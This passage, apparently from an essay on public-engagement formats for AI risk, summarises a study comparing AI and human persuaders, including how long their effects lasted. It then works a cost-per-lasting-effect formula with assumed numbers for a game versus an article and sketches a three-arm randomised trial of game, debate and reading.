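The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, which cut its factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were nearly as likely to suspect an accurate persuader of lying as an inaccurate one, and false claims were as strongly associated with feeling one had learned a lot as true claims were. These conversations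 are therefore a demanding benchmark for persuasion, but not a model for improving players' judgement.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised them by 6.6 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be zero. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans'. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

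These results measure agreement with positions on British policy on a 100-point scale, not estimates of the probability of catastrophe. People may also forget a text conversation sooner than an evening with a dozen other players. But if 14 minutes with a skilled debater can shift opinions by 8 points and almost none of that shift remains by the following year, a designer can't assume that a shift measured at the end of a game will last.

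### Putting the formats on one scale

A funder choosing between a game, a debate and an article needs to combine what each does to a person with how many people it reaches and what it costs. One way is to calculate

effect × share that persists × people reached ÷ cost.

The product of the first two terms is the treatment effect at follow-up, so a trial that questions both groups again after three months measures it directly. The comparison below, between a four-hour game for 12 people and a ten-minute article that 1,000 people finish, uses assumed values for every input.

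| Assumption | Game | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect on the risk estimate | 6 points | 2 points |
| Share that persists after three months | 40% | 20% |
| People who finish | 12 | 1,000 |
| Cost to the organisers | £600 | £2,000 |

The game produces 6 × 0.4 × 12 = 28.8 points of lasting change in total across its players, or 4.8 points per £100. The article produces 2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 400 points, or 20 per £100. The article therefore produces about four times as much lasting change per pound, even though the game has six times the lasting effect on each person and costs less to run.

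The article reaches 83 times as many people as the game, which outweighs all the game's advantages combined. If only 240 people finished the article for the same £2,000, the two would tie. The organisers should therefore count people who reach the end, because 1,000 clicks could easily mean fewer than 240 finished articles.

Using participants' time instead of the organisers' money changes which input matters. If every participant spends the same number of hours, the number of people cancels out:

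game: 6 × 0.4 ÷ 4 hours = 0.6 points per hour

article: 2 × 0.2 ÷ (1/6 hour) = 2.4 points per hour.

Now the game does worse because it takes 24 times as long. To do equally well, it would need a lasting effect of 9.6 points, which is more than its assumed effect on the night it is played. A charity with a small budget will probably care more about the first calculation, and a ministry deciding how its officials should spend an afternoon may care more about the second.

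Of the formula's inputs, researchers know least about the share of the effect that persists. If the article kept only 5% of its effect, as the human persuaders did, its score would fall to 5 points per £100, almost the same as the game's. The score also gives a one-point rise the same weight for a minister as for a casual reader, and it counts any rise in the risk estimate as a benefit, even if the higher estimate is no more accurate. A funder who cares about understanding can replace the risk estimate in the formula with a test score, measured in standard deviations.

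### A trial of all three

No published study appears to have directly compared an AI-risk game, a debate and a text. Comparing results across separate studies is a poor substitute because their participants, questions and years differ. A three-arm trial would recruit people willing to do any of the three and randomly assign each person to play a two-hour game, attend a two-hour debate or read for up to two hours.

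The game, the debate and the reading have to present the same arguments. A debate presents both sides, so comparing it with a one-sided game would mix up the effect of the format with the effect of hearing objections. The researchers could list the arguments and counterarguments and check that all three groups encounter every one. Readers could get an edited transcript of the debate, and the game could introduce the objections through its characters or in the debriefing.

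The trial would also need several pairs of debaters and several facilitators. With only one pair, an unusually charming speaker could make debates in general look persuasive. Everyone at a debate hears the same speakers and applause, so the analysis has to treat each debate as a group, as it does each gaming table, which makes the debate arm expensive.

Participants would answer the same questions about risk, worry and policy before the session, immediately after it and three months later. They would also judge claims about AI and answer one or two crux questions. An independent survey company should ask the questions, to limit demand effects. The researchers should name one main comparison in advance, such as how well participants who played the game understand the subject after three months compared with those who read the text.

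If estimates rose equally in all three groups, the researchers couldn't tell whether the formats or the news had raised them. If the budget allows, they should add a fourth group on a waiting list, which gets its choice of game, debate or text after the last questionnaire.
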